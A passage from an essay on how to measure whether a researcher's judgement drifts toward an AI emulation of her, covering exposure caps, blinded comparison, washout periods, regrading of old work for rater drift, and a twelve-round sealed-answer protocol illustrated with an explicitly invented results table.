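The Toronto team that studied the kidney model recommended limiting clinicians' exposure to it. The experiment with faces gives some support to such a limit, because people hardly drifted until after their first fifty trials with the network. Nobody knows how many answers a researcher could review before starting to drift.

If a cap halves the number of answers she reviews, she may absorb half as much per round, but the developer also gets half as many corrections. In the equations, the point where she and the emulation meet depends only on the ratio of these two rates, so they reach the same point more slowly.

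The cap should therefore apply mainly to reading that produces no corrections, such as using the emulation as an everyday assistant. Limiting Branwen's formal reviews to ten a month would achieve little if he read the rest of his model's daily output for pleasure. A developer can also retrain the emulation on her older writing, which adds corrections without exposing her to more of its output.

### Giving the jobs to different people

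Only the original researcher can supply the comparison answers, but a colleague can judge them. The researcher would write fresh answers and never read the emulation's, and the colleague would decide whether each pair recommended the same thing. The colleague's own taste in research matters less here than in TASTE, because the task is to compare two answers rather than choose the better project.

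The colleague shouldn't know which answer is the researcher's. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of blinding by giving three senior radiologists diagnostic material from either the AI or a junior doctor. When asked to identify the source, the radiologists were right 27% of the time, wrong 25% of the time and unsure the rest of the time. But ultrasound images show little personal style, and a colleague who has read the researcher's emails for years may recognise her writing immediately.

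With this separation, the developer loses the researcher's corrections, which are the best information about where the emulation goes wrong. If the colleague corrects the emulation instead, it will start to resemble the colleague. The developer could ask the researcher to review some topics and write comparison answers on others, but a rule she learned while reviewing one topic would carry over to her answers on another.

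Keeping a researcher separate from her emulation is also hard, as the nurse practitioner's two roles showed. If the emulation were useful, its ideas would reach her through students' plans and colleagues' papers even if she never read its output.

Colleagues who know her work but haven't read the emulation may not be able to replace her as the reference. They would have to judge whether an answer sounds like something she would have written two years ago, and in the Dennett experiment, experts on his work often failed to pick out his answers. These colleagues also mostly know her finished papers, which contain few of the half-formed judgements she makes in an ordinary week. They are more useful if they answer the same questions for themselves in each round. Their answers can then show whether views are changing across the whole field, though not what she would have thought.

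### Pauses between rounds

Medical researchers often leave a gap, called a washout, before asking someone to judge the same cases again. In *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, Chen and Bo (2025) describe a planned study in which clinicians assess influenza cases alone and then again four weeks later with a model's risk scores. The gap is meant "to reduce recall effects", but they don't explain why they chose four weeks. Lin and colleagues don't explain the length of their one-month gap either.

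A month between readings of the same case seems to be a convention. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that the gap is often at least that long. Practice varies widely, though. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory of earlier images could have affected the results. Reported gaps ranged from one day to two years, and the median across all experiments that gave the information was 14 days. More recently, the gap was one week in *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* and more than six months in *Bringing light to the reading room*.

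Haygood and colleagues cite a study in which 50 days were enough to remove any conscious memory of the images. Research on non-medical pictures found that people forgot fastest in the first month, but might still recognise a year later the pictures they remembered after that month. A gap of four weeks is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown that it is long enough.

The bigger problem for an emulation is that a washout lets people forget particular cases, but a researcher can forget every answer she reviewed and still keep the standards she picked up from them. Chen and Bo's clinicians work alone first, so their pause doesn't have to undo any influence from the model. The researcher has already reviewed the emulation's answers, so her pause does have to undo their influence.

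The experiment on attitudes to social media gives a rough idea of how well a pause might work. About 60% of the shift in opinion remained after three weeks. If the shift kept fading at that rate, half would remain after four weeks and 13% after twelve. Forgetting usually slows down, so more of the shift may remain than these figures suggest. A long pause could also do harm, because people forget where their ideas came from. This is another reason to keep a written list of the emulation's ideas.

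### Regrading old work

Examiners can check more directly whether scoring standards have changed. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American school students, describes its use of trend scoring, in which current scorers mark answers from an earlier year that other scorers have already marked. In 2020, for instance, scorers regraded reading answers by nine-year-olds from 2012, according to *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* from the US National Center for Education Statistics. Because the answers are the same, a systematic difference in the marks must come from the scoring. Testers call this rater drift.

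A researcher could regrade texts she judged before the first round, such as students' proposals. If she now approves plans for larger datasets that she used to call wasteful, her standard has changed.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) shows why the texts have to be the same. At a medical school's practical exam, examiners marked filmed performances in between live students. Some saw a particular film early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, films averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The filmed performances were the same, so the examiners had become stricter. The exam's scores as a whole showed no such trend.

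Earlier studies of similar exams found that examiners became more lenient in one case and stricter in another, although the studies couldn't rule out changes in the students. Those examiners weren't reading AI text, and tiredness or habit can also shift a standard. So if a researcher starts to judge the same old work differently, that is evidence that she has changed, but it doesn't show that her emulation changed her.

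The choice of texts to regrade can make her standard seem to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose her standard is the same, but she has a one-in-five chance of contradicting her earlier verdict on any old text. If her colleague gives her 20 texts, 18 of which she originally approved, she will now approve about 15 on average and seem stricter. If she had originally rejected 18 of the 20, she would now approve about five instead of two and seem more lenient.

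*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) demonstrates the same problem with exam scores. It groups answers by their original score, then compares the new scores in each group with second scores that answers with the same original score received at the time. In the paper's simulations, this method worked, while the usual comparison of averages was misleading. To use it, a researcher would judge a set of texts twice before the first round. If she reversed 20% of her rejections then and reverses 50% now, her standard has loosened.

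NCES has a rule for how much change is acceptable. Agreement across years should stay within 8 percentage points of the earlier agreement between scorers on simple questions, and within 10 points on complex ones. With 20 texts, 8 points is less than two verdicts, so a researcher would need to regrade far more than 20 to apply such a rule.

Once testers have measured a drift, they can adjust for it. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that this makes two groups of scorers comparable without deciding which group was better. A colleague could likewise convert a researcher's recent verdicts to her old standard without claiming that the old standard was right. The drift may also be small. The testing company Measurement Incorporated reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale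 Assessment Program* that drift changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales of more than 400 points. But scorers in that programme drifted in both directions, which would partly cancel out, and a researcher has no other scorers to offset her drift.

### Twelve rounds with 240 sealed problems

Sealed and fresh answers are most informative together. Suppose that a researcher answers 240 problems before reading anything by her emulation. A colleague shuffles the problems into twelve batches of 20, so that the later ones are no harder than the earlier ones, and locks her answers away. Each month then goes as follows:

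1. The colleague opens one batch, and the researcher answers its 20 problems again without seeing her sealed answers.
2. The emulation answers the same 20 problems.
3. Someone who doesn't know which answers are sealed and which are fresh marks whether the emulation's answer matches each of them.
4. Only then does the researcher review any of the emulation's new work.

At 15 minutes per problem, she spends 60 hours on the sealed answers and five hours a month on the fresh ones. The table shows invented results, grouped three rounds at a time because the 20 problems in a single round are too few to show much.

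| Rounds | Matches with sealed answers | Matches with fresh answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 36 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 1 |
| 4–6 | 38 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 4 |
| 7–9 | 40 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 6 |
| 10–12 | 41 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 9 |

A developer with only the fresh answers would report that fidelity had risen from 62% to 83%. Against the sealed answers, it rose from 60% to 68%. If the researcher hadn't changed, both sets of answers would be samples of the same opinions, and the emulation would match them about equally often. The gap instead grew from 2 points to 15, which suggests that she has changed.

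An uneven split could still be luck. Suppose that in the last three rounds the emulation matched only the fresh answer on 12 problems and only the sealed answer on three. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. A single round might split four to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

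Even a difference that isn't due to chance doesn't prove that she has absorbed anything from the emulation, because the emulation may have followed her. Suppose a series of failed replications convinces her that she needs more data, and the developer retrains the emulation on her recent writing to keep it current with her views. It will now match her fresh answers better than her sealed ones, although she has taken nothing from it.

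The colleague can check for this by keeping an unaltered copy of the first emulation, which can't shift towards her, and giving it every batch as well. If her fresh answers match the copy better than her sealed ones do, and by a growing margin, she has moved towards it.

The researcher's views might have changed in the same way without the emulation, if the same new papers would have persuaded her. Comparing her answers with those of colleagues who haven't seen the emulation's answers to the same problems can show whether their views are changing too. Randomly withholding some of the emulation's answers from her gives a better estimate of how much it influences her.

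A steady difference doesn't prove independence either, because she may adopt some of the emulation's habits and react against others. The colleague should also count how often her fresh answers match her sealed ones. If they match less often than her answers did in a retest before the first round, she has changed.

### Where the sealed record gives out

By the last round, the sealed answers are a year old. If an emulation fails to match them, it may be out of date, or it may have kept up with changes in her thinking that the answers don't reflect. No sealed answers are left after that round, and she can't write independent replacements because she has spent a year reading the emulation's work. Using ten problems a round would make the answers last twice as long but make each round's score even noisier. The colleague could reuse old batches to test new versions, but a developer who keeps seeing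 the results will gradually tune the emulation to those problems.

She also can't seal answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet. If someone publishes a new way of detecting deception in June, the problems she answered in January won't cover it. New questions like this are often where people most want an emulation's help and where its predictions are hardest to trust. A score based on sealed problems will therefore probably make the emulation look more reliable than it is.

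There is also no second copy of the researcher who spent the year without an emulation and could serve as a comparison, as an untreated group does in a drug trial. Studying twenty researchers could show how much people typically absorb from their emulations, which would help a developer decide how cautious to be, but it wouldn't show how much this researcher had absorbed.

Finally, AI has probably already had some influence on her baseline and her colleagues' answers, judging by changes in the vocabulary of papers and podcasts. If a developer builds her emulation on a model that everyone in her field also uses as a chatbot, she can pick up that model's habits without reading the emulation. Her colleagues may pick them up too, and comparing her with them would then make the model's influence look like ordinary progress in the field.
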